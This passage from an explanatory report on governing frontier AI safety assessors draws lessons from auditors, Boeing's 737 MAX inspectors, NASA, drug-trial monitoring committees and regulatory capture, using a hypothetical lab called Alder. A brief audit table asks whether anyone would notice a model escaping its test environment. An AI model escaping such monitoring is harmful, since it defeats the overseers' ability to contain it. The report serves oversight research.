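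### Could strong inspection or liability solve the problem?

A client-paid auditor might be honest if false reports were usually discovered. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors seem to have become more accurate at factories that still paid them once they realized that engineers might check their work, which gives this idea some support. Duflo and colleagues also found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. Reputation may matter more in frontier AI, where there are few evaluators. But the researchers point out that in the United States, reports have not stayed reliable without oversight from regulators, even in markets with very few auditors.

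Inspectors have to catch enough false reports that evaluators expect to lose money by filing them. Suppose a lenient report brings an evaluator $50,000 in repeat business, and getting caught costs it $500,000. The evaluator profits from leniency unless inspectors catch more than 10 percent of false reports. If they caught only about one in 17, roughly New York's record if the comptroller's findings hold up, the expected penalty would be about $29,000, and a purely self-interested evaluator would be lenient. Doubling the penalty would make leniency unprofitable. But auditors in Gujarat already risked losing their certification under the old system, and that risk did little to prevent false reports when almost nobody repeated their measurements.

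It also matters who is liable and for what. In New York, publishing a bad audit result gave evidence to anyone who wanted to sue the employer for discrimination, so employers had a reason to hide the audit. Making auditors liable for errors in their reports would give them a reason to look harder, but it would not make employers publish the findings.

Repeat checks could work quite well for AI tests with countable results. Suppose Alder's chosen evaluator reports that the model solved 6 of 50 hacking tasks, when a thorough test would find 12. If a second team thoroughly retests 10 tasks picked at random, it has about a 76 percent chance of including at least one of the six successes that the evaluator missed, which would make a penalty for poor testing a real threat.

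A judgment that the overall risk is "very low" is much harder to check. In Gujarat, engineers could measure the pollution again, and the central fund could pay auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe that way, and two careful teams might disagree without either being lenient. Even for the hacking test, the second team would need access to the same version of the model, and Alder decides who gets it.

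## Does it matter whom the assessor reports to?

An in-house assessor always depends on the company for a salary, but the company can choose whom the assessor reports to. Internal auditors report to the board, and the evidence that this makes them more candid is mixed. Companies with good internal audit units tend to have fewer accounting problems. In two experiments, however, auditors who reported to the board were in some ways easier on management than auditors who reported to management.

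### How internal audit works

A board sets up an internal audit unit by approving a charter, which defines what the unit checks, what it can demand to see and where its reports go. The head of the unit, usually called the chief audit executive, has two reporting lines. The 2016 edition of the Institute of Internal Auditors' *International Standards for the Professional Practice of Internal Auditing*, since replaced, gave this person "direct and unrestricted access" to both the board and senior management.

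The line to the board usually runs to its audit committee. It covers the charter, the audit plan, the auditors' work and their results, according to *Internal audit quality and resistance to pressure*. The line to management is for daily matters. At Alder, the arrangement might look like this:

| Matter | Who handles it |
|---|---|
| What the auditors may examine | The audit committee, which approves the charter |
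| What they check this year, and with what budget | The audit committee, after the chief audit executive proposes a plan |
| What they find | The audit committee, with a copy to managers so they can fix the problem |
| The chief audit executive's appointment, pay and dismissal | The audit committee |
| Office space, travel and leave | A senior manager |

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes how such a unit could work at an AI company. Two or more auditors might spend two to four weeks on one question, such as whether Alder's hacking tests are thorough enough. They would read the testing policy, interview engineers and sit in on meetings. They could repeat a risk calculation, or ask an engineer to break a rule on purpose to see if anyone notices. The chief audit executive could tell the board if a manager refused to show the auditors something, or if managers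 accepted too much risk and wouldn't reconsider.

Companies can most easily neglect the row on appointment, pay and dismissal. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the US Securities and Exchange Commission considered making audit committees responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing internal auditors, but it dropped the idea. *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) quotes an audit committee member at a Nasdaq company who said that its head of internal audit "technically" reported to the committee's chair, but that "in reality, he reports to the CEO."

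### What the company data show

Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, combined six features of each company's internal audit unit into one quality score. They compared the scores with two signs of earnings management, which means adjusting the accounts to make profits look better. The signs were abnormal accruals, which are gaps between profit and cash that a company's circumstances don't explain, and repeatedly only just meeting analysts' profit forecasts. Companies with higher scores showed less of both, but because the six features were combined, we can't tell from the score which of them mattered.

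Ege looked at misconduct itself, using 1,398 yearly records from 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. Misconduct meant government enforcement actions for fraud or bribery, or shareholder lawsuits that ended in a settlement. The quality score was based on the auditors' experience, professional certificates and training, the unit's budget, whether the unit reported to the audit committee, and whether the company used it to train future managers.

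For a company that was average in every other respect, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a yearly chance of misconduct of about 1.1 percent instead of 1.6 percent.

Ege then split the score into competence and objectivity. Companies with more competent auditors had less misconduct, but objectivity made no detectable difference. When Ege put all six features into the same analysis, only professional certificates had a statistically significant link with misconduct.

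That finding is only weak evidence against the view that the reporting line is what matters. The objectivity measure depended mainly on the unit's budget and on whether the unit formally reported to the audit committee. The share of companies with that formal reporting line rose from 51 percent in 2000 to more than 90 percent from 2004 onward, so there were few companies without one to use as a comparison.

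For *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016), Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues asked 189 chief internal auditors at large US companies how much influence the audit committee had over their work compared with management. This was a better measure than the formal reporting line, which could mean little in practice, since 96 percent of chief internal auditors in an earlier survey had agreed that they reported to the audit committee. The study measured competence by the auditors' average hourly cost. Its results support the view that internal audit improves financial reporting only when it is both competent and independent.

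Suppose an Alder auditor has an 80 percent chance of noticing a faulty test, but only a 10 percent chance of telling the board about a fault once noticed. The board would learn of 8 percent of the faults. Training the auditor to notice every fault would raise that to only 10 percent, while increasing the chance of reporting to 80 percent instead would raise it to 64 percent.

Ege also tested whether competence and objectivity strengthen each other and found no evidence that they do. The two studies measured different outcomes, and the formal reporting line may also be a poor guide to who has influence. A study of Malaysian companies, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, gives independence some further support, but it is weak because the result changed direction with the sample. The study initially found that companies with better internal audit had *more*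 abnormal accruals. When the researchers left out companies that outsourced their internal audit or had political connections, better internal audit was associated with fewer abnormal accruals, and organizational independence was one of the features that contributed to this link.

None of these studies can prove that good auditors prevent misconduct, because a board that cares about honesty may both hire good auditors and pick honest executives. Executives who plan to commit fraud also have a reason to keep the audit unit small and inexperienced. Ege adjusted for differences in boards and outside auditors, and found that companies caught in misconduct later hired more experienced and better qualified internal auditors. Those boards may have believed that good auditors deter misconduct, or they may have wanted the company to look reformed.

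Ege tried to get closer to a causal answer by predicting each company's audit quality from the average of other companies in the same industry. The predicted quality had no significant link with misconduct. Ege's data came from a voluntary survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors. Prawitt and colleagues had used the same survey, so the two studies don't fully confirm each other.

It is also unclear how well the results extend beyond accounting. For other misconduct, such as bribery, a higher overall score on Ege's measure still predicted fewer cases, but neither competence nor objectivity did on its own. AI safety failures are probably more like this other misconduct, because AI safety has no set of accounts that must balance.

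### Bank risk officers

A laboratory's safety team is more like a bank's risk department than its internal audit unit, because it helps managers decide how much risk to take. Two studies of banks are therefore relevant.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and returns on equity during the 2007–2008 crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else.

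In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of the strength and independence of the risk function at US bank holding companies. The index included whether a bank had a chief risk officer and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it and less exposure to rare, very large losses.

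Of the company studies, these are the most relevant to frontier AI, because they concern rare disasters and the people who help set the limits. But cautious banks may both give their risk officers more power and make safer loans. The index also combines several features, so it can't isolate the effect of the reporting line. A bank's shareholders lose a lot of money when its loans go bad, whereas most of the damage from a dangerous AI model could fall on people outside the company, so an AI company's board might have less reason to listen to a risk officer than a bank's board does.

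### Why auditors may go easier when the board is listening

Experiments, in which the researchers decide who reports to whom, are less encouraging about the line to the board.

*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. Auditors felt more personally threatened when reporting a high risk of fraud to the audit committee than when reporting it to management. Those who reported to the committee also rated the risk lower. According to Ege, the auditors feared that the committee would overreact and that management would retaliate.

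Reporting to the board can make an auditor's findings more consequential without protecting the auditor from executives. Suppose an Alder auditor discovers that the safety team made only one attempt at each hacking task. If the auditor tells the head of safety, the team can quietly run more tests by the end of the week. If the auditor tells the audit committee, the directors may call in lawyers and delay the launch, and the executives will want to know who raised the issue. If those executives can still influence the auditor's bonus or next job, the auditor has a good reason to write "moderate risk" instead of "high risk."

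Ege suggests that giving the audit committee control over the chief audit executive's job and pay, as in the table for Alder, might protect auditors. But giving the committee more power in general may not be enough. Rose, Rose and Norman (2013), in *Is the objectivity of internal audit compromised*, tested how willing 74 internal auditors were to resist managers who wanted to record revenue too aggressively. The auditors were less objective when the researchers gave the audit committee more power. The experiment doesn't establish why, but a stronger committee may have made each disagreement with management more dangerous for the auditor, or the auditors may have expected the committee to deal with the problem itself.

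The same three researchers ran both experiments, so it helps that another team got a partly similar result. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Interaction Effect of Management Training Ground*, gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case in which management favored a major investment more than the audit committee did. To the researchers' surprise, the auditors' recommendations were more favorable to the investment when they reported to the committee.

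All three experiments used hypothetical cases. Real auditors have more to lose, both from offending an executive and from missing a fraud. A lower risk rating can also be the more accurate one, since auditors can exaggerate. The experiments still give good reason to doubt that changing whom auditors report to will, by itself, make their reports franker.

### Auditors who want to become managers

An internal auditor's next job can matter as much to their objectivity as whom they report to now. More than half of companies with an internal audit unit use it as a training ground, where people spend a short time before moving into management, according to *The Effect of Using the Internal Audit Function* (Messier, Reynolds and colleagues, 2011). The paper reports that outside auditors charge these companies higher fees. In an experiment, outside auditors considered internal auditors in training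 posts less objective than others but no less competent.

That experiment measured what outsiders believe, but Rose and colleagues tested internal auditors themselves. Those who expected to move into senior management were more likely to accept aggressive accounting. In the experiment by Hoos and colleagues, auditors whose department was a training ground for management leaned toward management's view of risk when they reported to management. For career auditors, the reporting line made no significant difference.

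Training posts also have a benefit. *The value to management of using the internal audit function* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2018) found that managers rely more on recommendations from auditors in these posts, mainly because they see those auditors as more talented. Alder might get better recruits and more cooperation by promising auditors a management career, but the promise would also give auditors a reason to please the managers they audit.

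Some problems may be hard for any internal auditor to report. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) found that internal auditors were less likely to classify a failure as a material weakness (a serious flaw in a company's controls) when it involved "tone at the top" than when it involved a specific process. An Alder auditor would similarly find it easier to report a missing test log than to report that the chief executive treats the tests as a formality.

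### Internal audit at an AI company

Schuett's main argument for internal audit at AI companies is that directors often work part-time and depend on executives for information. A head of research whose career would benefit from a launch might play down its risks. A chief audit executive could tell the board how far to trust the company's risk reports. Schuett suggests starting with this executive and two full-time auditors.

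The unit could also receive warnings from employees, such as the one two OpenAI employees reportedly gave executives before the Hugging Face break-in. An internal auditor could have taken that warning to the board without the executives' permission, but the experiment by Norman and colleagues suggests the auditor might have toned it down.

In a survey that Schuett cites, 86 percent of 51 experts agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should have an internal audit team. But Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence for the benefits, and none from AI companies. An audit team would also cost money and slow down some decisions, and its usefulness would depend heavily on whether its members were able and willing to find faults.

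Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out a more detailed design. They divide the work into three levels, which at Alder might look like this:

| Level | A question for Alder's auditors | How quickly the answer goes out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Did the hacking test bring out the model's full ability? | Quickly | High |
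| System | Would anyone notice if a model escaped its test environment? | Less quickly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the person who approved the release know that the model could solve 12 tasks? | Slowly | Low |

Governance audits are the cheapest kind, but they can miss technical failures. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. It had written policies and lists of risks but had not fixed known flaws in its software. A laboratory could likewise have an excellent release procedure and a broken monitoring system.

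Audits are also hard to time. Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas about once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days. A yearly audit would miss about two out of three releases. Even a quick review takes six to eight weeks, around half the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues recommend yearly audits as a minimum, with faster reviews when something unexpected happens and automated checks for companies that can afford them.

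Gomez and colleagues favor a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive material could stay with the internal staff. Bringing in specialists would help with the shortage of people who understand both auditing and frontier AI, and it would make the findings more credible to outsiders. Gomez and colleagues also warn that people who move from a safety team into internal audit should not check controls they recently helped design. The research on training posts suggests a similar limit for people leaving internal audit, who should not spend their last months checking the team they are about to join.

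### Do the laboratories have such a unit?

Schuett reported in 2023, based on public documents, that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta appeared to have internal audit teams but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so Alphabet's auditors could in principle examine it. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety frameworks.

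Since then, Anthropic has begun commissioning a yearly outside check on whether it followed its policy's main procedures, and companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have promised an internal check. Neither commitment shows that a laboratory has a permanent audit unit that reports directly to the board.

Going public can also push a company to create an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange has required listed companies to have one since 2006. Nasdaq proposed a similar rule in 2013 but shelved it after companies objected to the cost. However, an audit unit created to meet a listing rule could spend all its time on financial controls and never review a model's safety tests.

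Even a good audit report is of limited use if the directors can't judge it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is fairly well equipped to do so because its chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, a drug company's chief executive and a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, although drug companies have long experience with safety trials. An auditor who reported to that committee would at least avoid reporting to Anthropic's own executives, who sit on the full board.

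Knowledge of auditing may help directors too. Puccia (2024) argues in *The Effect of Audit Committee Internal Audit Expertise on Financial Reporting* that internal audit work gives people a deep understanding of a company's risks and operations. A director with that background would know to ask how many attempts Alder's team made at each hacking task and who decided to stop. The director would probably still need help judging whether ten attempts were enough from someone who understands the models and does not work for the team that tested them.

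## Does the power to stop a release change outcomes?

An assessor who can stop a release doesn't have to persuade a board to act. The evidence on whether this power changes outcomes comes mostly from case studies, many of them about disasters, so it can't show how often vetoes work, but it does show why people with a veto often don't use it. Boeing employees could withhold safety approvals for the 737 MAX, but the plane entered service with a fatal flaw. The committees that monitor clinical trials can usually only give advice, but advice from one of them ended a drug project on which Pfizer had spent about $800 million.

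### What makes a veto usable

Suppose Alder's head of safety can block any release. The head of safety needs the test results early to use that power. If the team learns the night before launch that the model can solve 12 hacking tasks, it has no time to check the result, and Alder has already promised the model to customers.

A written standard also helps, because without one the veto looks like one person's opinion. If the framework sets the limit at 10, the head of safety can point to a rule that managers accepted before they knew the score.

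The head of safety also needs protection from dismissal and from quieter penalties, such as a smaller bonus or a worse job. Finally, overruling the veto should have consequences for the chief executive. If a private phone call is enough to overrule it, the veto amounts to advice. A chief executive who has to publish the reasons for overruling will probably do so only when they seem good enough to defend after an accident.

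A weakness at any one of these points can make the veto fail. Suppose four things must happen, each with an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened: the head of safety hears about a dangerous result in time, the result clearly breaks a rule, the head of safety dares to act, and the veto survives. The veto would then stop only about 41 percent of dangerous releases. The same conditions would affect whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could use its power to halt a release.

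### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees approve designs and inspect planes on its behalf. Boeing pays these employees, called unit members or authorized representatives, but they must represent the FAA's interests. They can refuse to approve anything that does not meet the regulations.

The 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Faulty readings from this sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

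The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several warnings and decisions that the FAA did not fully know about:

- In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic." Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
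- In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. Boeing employees feared that calling it new would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.
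- In June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight. Colleagues discounted them, and the representative did not tell the FAA.

Democratic staff wrote the report, but it draws heavily on Boeing's emails and presentations. It acknowledges that some of this silence broke no rule. Boeing was not required to share the simulator result, for example, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the plane's certification had followed the regulations. A representative who checked only for violations might therefore have had no clear reason to refuse approval. Even the chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

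Fear probably played a part too. More than 520 unit members took part in an internal Boeing survey in November 2016. Of the representatives who responded, 39 percent said they had experienced "undue pressure," 80 percent of them more than once. The survey also found that 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Boeing's chief executive later stressed that 97 percent understood how to report it, but knowing the procedure doesn't much help someone who is afraid to use it.

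Representatives who did go to the FAA could not count on its support. The House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for the 787.

People without any formal power to stop work had even less influence. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned that exhausted employees were skipping established procedures and recommended temporarily halting production. Pierson testified that the program's general manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing increased production instead. There is no evidence that the factory problems Pierson described contributed to the crashes.

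### What the 2020 reform changed

The FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible pressure on unit members in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to keep trying to eliminate or minimize interference with unit members (govinfo). Supervisors at companies that make large airliners can now face a civil penalty for interfering (FindLaw). The law's definition of interference includes other duties that conflict with a member's work for the FAA (Justia, *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, 2020).

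The law also requires the FAA to approve or reject each new member whom an aircraft design company has selected since January 2022. According to CustomsMobile, the FAA can let a company use someone provisionally for up to 30 days. However, Boeing still employs and pays the members.

Boeing also reorganized the unit to protect its members from retaliation. The FAA's 2024 *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which drew on more than 250 interviews, found that this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not ended them. Managers could still punish members through their pay or their ranking for furloughs. Some engineers had new supervisors "on paper" but had little or no contact with them and still reported to the old ones. Supervisors who controlled an engineer's pay could also take part in the yearly audit of that engineer's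 work for the FAA.

The panel asked Boeing for data on whether its measures were working, and Boeing provided none. FAA staff also said their managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either group. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (FAA, 2024).

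Pressure continued after the reform. In September 2025, the FAA said a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressured a member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had decided that the plane did not meet the standards (MPR News, 2025). The FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for this and hundreds of other violations between September 2023 and February 2024. This was the most the law allowed, but less than a tenth of what a new 737 MAX sells for.

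This case does not prove that the reform failed, because the member reached an unwelcome conclusion and the FAA found out about the pressure, which might not have happened in 2016. But nobody has measured whether members now refuse approval more often when they should.

The FAA can also withdraw Boeing's authority. After the crashes, it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX, and later did the same for the 787. It fully restored that authority in July 2026 after an eight-month safety review, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). In November, the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers, according to *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (Focal News, 2026).

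### NASA after Columbia

NASA tried to give its safety engineers more independence after the space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not get them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) said NASA's culture had to change. The board wanted to take some decisions away from shuttle managers, who also had to meet a budget and a launch schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick.

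The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority. According to Spaceflight Now, the authority would set technical standards, be the only body that could grant exceptions to them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so shuttle managers could not cut its budget. The board noted that the human space flight program had funded NASA's reliability office in the early 1960s, and that the office had disappeared from the organization charts by 1963.

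NASA set up an engineering and safety center to do independent tests and reviews, and made its chief engineer the technical authority. It soon replaced this arrangement with a broader one that has separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. Their pay does not come from the budgets of the projects they check. They can stop a project manager, but either side can take a dispute up the chain of command to NASA's administrator, who has the final say.

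In July 2006, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, launched the shuttle Discovery against the recommendations of the agency's chief engineer and its safety chief, who objected because foam could still break off the tank. Griffin explained his decision in public. The two officials did not fight it further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't show that Griffin was right, since even a flight with a 5 percent chance of disaster would return safely 19 times out of 20.

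A shuttle launch delay in 2009 is better evidence that decisions changed. A valve in the shuttle's fuel system had broken on an earlier flight, and engineers argued that they did not yet understand the danger. After a review meeting of more than 13 hours, managers postponed the launch again for more tests. The shuttle flew in March, about a month later than planned. Engineers had more influence than in 2003, but the memory of Columbia might have been enough to make managers listen.

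The shuttle's later safety record can't show whether the technical authority reduced the risk. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the last 22. Even if the risk had not changed, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 67 percent. NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles in orbit, so any improvement would be only partly due to the technical authority.

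### Committees that monitor clinical trials

Many large drug trials have a data monitoring committee, usually made up of outside doctors and statisticians. Patients, their doctors and the sponsor (often the drug's maker) normally do not know who is getting the drug and who the comparison treatment. The committee can see the results for each group while the trial is running. If the drug seems to be harming people, the committee can recommend that the sponsor stop the trial.

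In December 2006, Pfizer was testing the heart drug torcetrapib in a trial of about 15,000 patients, split evenly between the drug and a comparison group. The trial's committee saw that 82 patients taking the drug had died, versus 51 in the comparison group. If the drug made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug that weekend.

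The committee had no veto, but it had most of what makes a veto usable. It saw the deaths before Pfizer did, and its members had their main jobs elsewhere. Pfizer would also have found it very hard to explain to regulators, patients and courts why it had continued.

Committees also usually agree in advance on how strong the evidence must be before they recommend stopping. If a committee looks at the results five times and stops whenever a difference has less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, it will wrongly stop about 14 percent of trials in which the drug has no effect. Alder had the same problem when it kept retesting its model until the model passed. Many committees therefore require much stronger evidence at the early looks.

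A trial's monitoring committee has limited power. The sponsor usually picks and pays the members, can reject their advice, and can end the trial for business reasons without asking them. The committee also does not decide whether the drug goes on sale or what the sponsor tells the public. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine had been 79 percent effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring committee objected that the company might have used outdated data, and a government research institute made the objection public. Within days, AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76 percent.

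Some research reviewers can veto a study. In US research covered by the federal rules on human subjects, an ethics board must approve each study, and the institution's managers cannot approve one that the board has rejected.

| Who checks | Formal power | Who controls their jobs | What it costs to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's unit members | Can refuse approval on the FAA's behalf | Boeing, though the FAA must now approve new members | Little, if the FAA never hears of the objection |
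| NASA's technical authorities | Can stop a project manager but not the administrator | NASA, outside the project | The administrator has to take responsibility for the decision |
| A drug trial's monitoring committee | Can only recommend stopping | Mostly universities and hospitals, though the sponsor usually picks the members | The sponsor may have to justify continuing to regulators and patients |

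An AI company could copy the order in which people see trial results. Alder could send its hacking scores to an outside committee before anyone in the product division saw them, and everyone could agree in advance on a limit for those scores. This would work less well for dangers that Alder can't count. A trial committee can compare deaths in two groups, but Alder's committee would often have to judge how likely a disaster is before one has happened.

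### What happens to people who object

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. By their count, employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, outside auditors 10 percent and the securities regulator 7 percent. Inside knowledge was therefore valuable even when others had the official job of catching fraud.

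In 82 percent of the cases in which the employee's name was public, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed as a result.

Financial rewards seem to have led more employees to expose fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. These lawsuits are especially common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In one study, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care may differ from those industries in other ways. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many employees stayed silent.

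These findings suggest that a contract or whistleblower law that protects an AI assessor from dismissal is not enough. A company can keep employing the assessor but give them nothing important to do, much as Boeing's managers could still affect a unit member's pay. The board could guarantee the assessor's salary and duties for several years after a veto, or pay for a long notice period.

Rewards are harder to copy because a successful fraud case recovers money that can be shared, while blocking a dangerous model usually produces none.

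### The case against vetoes

Veto holders may be too cautious, because people will blame them for a disaster but rarely for a delay. Suppose releasing Alder's model now instead of next year would cause $200 million in expected damage, as in the earlier liability example, but bring hospitals and other users $500 million in benefits. The release does more good than harm on average, but the head of safety would get no credit for the benefits and would probably lose the job after a disaster, so blocking the release is personally safer. Some extra caution still makes sense when the worst outcome is permanent, since a delayed model can still be released later.

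A veto can also make everyone else less careful. Suppose Alder's engineers catch 90 percent of serious faults when they know nobody will check their work. A second team that independently caught 90 percent of the rest would raise the total to 99 percent. But if each team relies on the other and catches only 60 percent, together they will catch 84 percent, which is worse than the engineers did alone. The 737 MAX had many reviewers, and some of them made decisions with incomplete information because FAA offices communicated poorly. Requiring the chief executive to approve every release, even when someone else holds a veto, would keep responsibility clear.

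People may also avoid using a power if they could lose their position for it. Anyone thinking of blocking a major release at OpenAI will probably remember that most of the directors who fired Sam Altman soon had to leave. A veto may then go unused for years, and it is hard to know why. Managers may be fixing problems early because they expect a veto, or they may have learned that the assessor will never dare to use it. A record of the launches that changed after an assessor objected would help outsiders tell which.

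Alder's head of safety might use a more limited power more often. The company could let them delay any release for two weeks, after which the release could go ahead only if the board voted for it and published its reasons. A two-week delay is much less disruptive than an indefinite ban, so the head of safety would risk less by ordering a delay on incomplete evidence. The board would then have to make the harder decision of whether to release, with time to get advice from people who do not work for Alder.

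## Can an outside regulator or industry body be captured too?

A government regulator or an industry standards body doesn't earn money when a company releases a model, but it can still come to serve the companies it oversees. Economists call this regulatory capture. Capture is hard to measure, because a regulator that rarely objects may be dealing with well-run companies. The clearest evidence that some regulators are stricter than others comes from US banks, where state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same bank. Federal examiners lower the bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners do.

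### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. An industry may want cash from the state, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or price controls. Stigler thought limits on competitors were often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts rivals who want a share of it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for instance, had not let a new trunk airline start since 1938.

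The public loses these contests because each person has little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $5 a year each and brings five companies $100 million each. All five companies will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, since nobody would hire one to save $5 a year. ProMarket (2021) lists lobbying, campaign money and jobs for politicians after they leave office among the ways a small group of producers can press its case.

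Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul business from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where rail trips were longer (so trucks were less of a threat), and where the roads were better. Together, these factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. But a regulator protecting the public would also consider road quality, since heavy trucks damage poor roads.

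Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture," as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A critique on ProMarket says he overclaimed by writing that industries acquire regulation "as a rule." Airlines are a good counterexample because Congress deregulated them in 1978 although most opposed it.

### How a regulator comes to depend on an industry

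Funding is the most obvious way to capture a regulator. The US Office of Thrift Supervision got its revenue largely from fees paid by the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could change regulators by changing its charter. Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue. Its failure in 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. According to *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), a congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delays in corrective action, caused by inconsistent oversight by the office and a second regulator.

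A regulator may also depend on the industry for information, as the FAA depended on Boeing employees. An AI regulator could be in an even weaker position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that companies now choose whether to grant access to their models, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements.

Officials may also go easy on a company because they hope to work there. Or they may come to see the world as the industry does, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture." An official who talks to laboratory staff every week and never meets anyone harmed by a model may adopt the laboratories' view of what is reasonable without expecting any favor in return. Cultural capture is very hard to prove, partly because the industry's view is sometimes right.

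### Bank examiners who took turns

Under a 1994 US law, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, 12 or 18 months apart. Both groups apply the same rules and rate each bank's overall condition from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market swings.

Because the schedule is fixed in advance, federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive when a bank is in trouble. Any consistent difference in their ratings of the same bank should therefore come from the examiners. Agarwal and colleagues used this natural experiment to compare them. The main sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 through 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

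Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest for the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgment. That is a bad sign for AI, because a verdict such as "very low risk" leaves even more room for judgment.

Under federal examiners, the banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made less profit. Some also seem to have tidied up their accounts shortly before a federal visit, so the true difference in severity may be larger than the study measured.

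Tougher ratings are not necessarily more accurate, since a state examiner may know the local banks better. But states with especially lenient examiners had more bank failures, and a wide gap between a bank's state and federal ratings predicted severe trouble at that bank later. These are only correlations, but they make it unlikely that federal examiners were simply too strict.

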